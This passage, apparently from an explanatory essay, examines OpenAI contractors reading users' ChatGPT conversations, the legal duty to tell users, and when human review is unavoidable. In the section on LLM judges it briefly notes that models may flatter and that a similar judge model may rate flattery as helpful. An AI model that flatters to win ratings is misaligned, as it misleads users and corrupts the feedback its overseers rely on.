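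404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea. Constantin argues that *EDPS v SRB* settles the main legal point, because OpenAI's duty to inform users applied when it collected the conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify anyone. Constantin seems right about when the duty applied, but whether OpenAI met it depends on what its notices said at that time. A help page that users have to search for is weak evidence that it did.

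Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so for users who have switched on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats.

Posner's own writing gives a reason not to rely on the filter. In a 2004 case about hospital records, TeachPrivacy recounts, he wrote that "there would be an invasion of privacy" even if nobody could identify the patient from a redacted record. A ChatGPT user might feel the same if a stranger read an account of her divorce with the names removed.

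#### Why pay people when a model can grade?

OpenAI already had LLM judges that could grade over a million conversations, and using hundreds of contractors is slower and more expensive. It probably used contractors partly because a judge built on a model similar to the one it grades may rate a flattering reply as warm and helpful. Flattery can also win people over, but their ratings give the company a standard that doesn't come from another model.

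Contractors can object to something the rubric doesn't cover and explain why. The company also needs some human labels to check its judges against.

These are good reasons to have people read some conversations, but they don't explain why people had to read the conversations of users who didn't know about it. A company could ask users for separate, explicit permission for human reading, give contractors the conversations of those who agreed, and have software grade the rest. Volunteers' conversations would be less representative, but the company could partly measure the difference by running the same judge on both groups.

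### When people still have to look

Even a company that grades only with software will sometimes have to let someone read a conversation.

| What happens | Who reads the text | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a suspected child abuse image | Usually the provider's reviewers | US law requires providers to report apparent abuse images they know of, but not to search for them |
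| A court orders the company to hand over logs | Lawyers, police or the court | Yes, if the order is valid and the text still exists |
| Someone challenges an automated decision that seriously affects them | A member of staff who can change it | The GDPR often gives the person a right to human review |
| Someone asks for a copy of their data | Possibly staff, to protect other people whom it mentions | The GDPR requires a copy, but software can do much of the work |
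| A judge flags a dangerous dose | A doctor at the clinic | Someone has to check the letter to protect the patient, whatever the law says |

How much the person opens also matters. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one email attachment to a known child abuse image and stopped the email. An analyst at the national clearinghouse for such reports then opened the email and all four attachments, three of which the software hadn't matched. According to the Cato Institute, the appeals court treated opening the email as a search under the Fourth Amendment. A grading system can reduce this kind of overreach by showing the reviewer only the flagged item at first and recording a reason each time the reviewer asks to see more.
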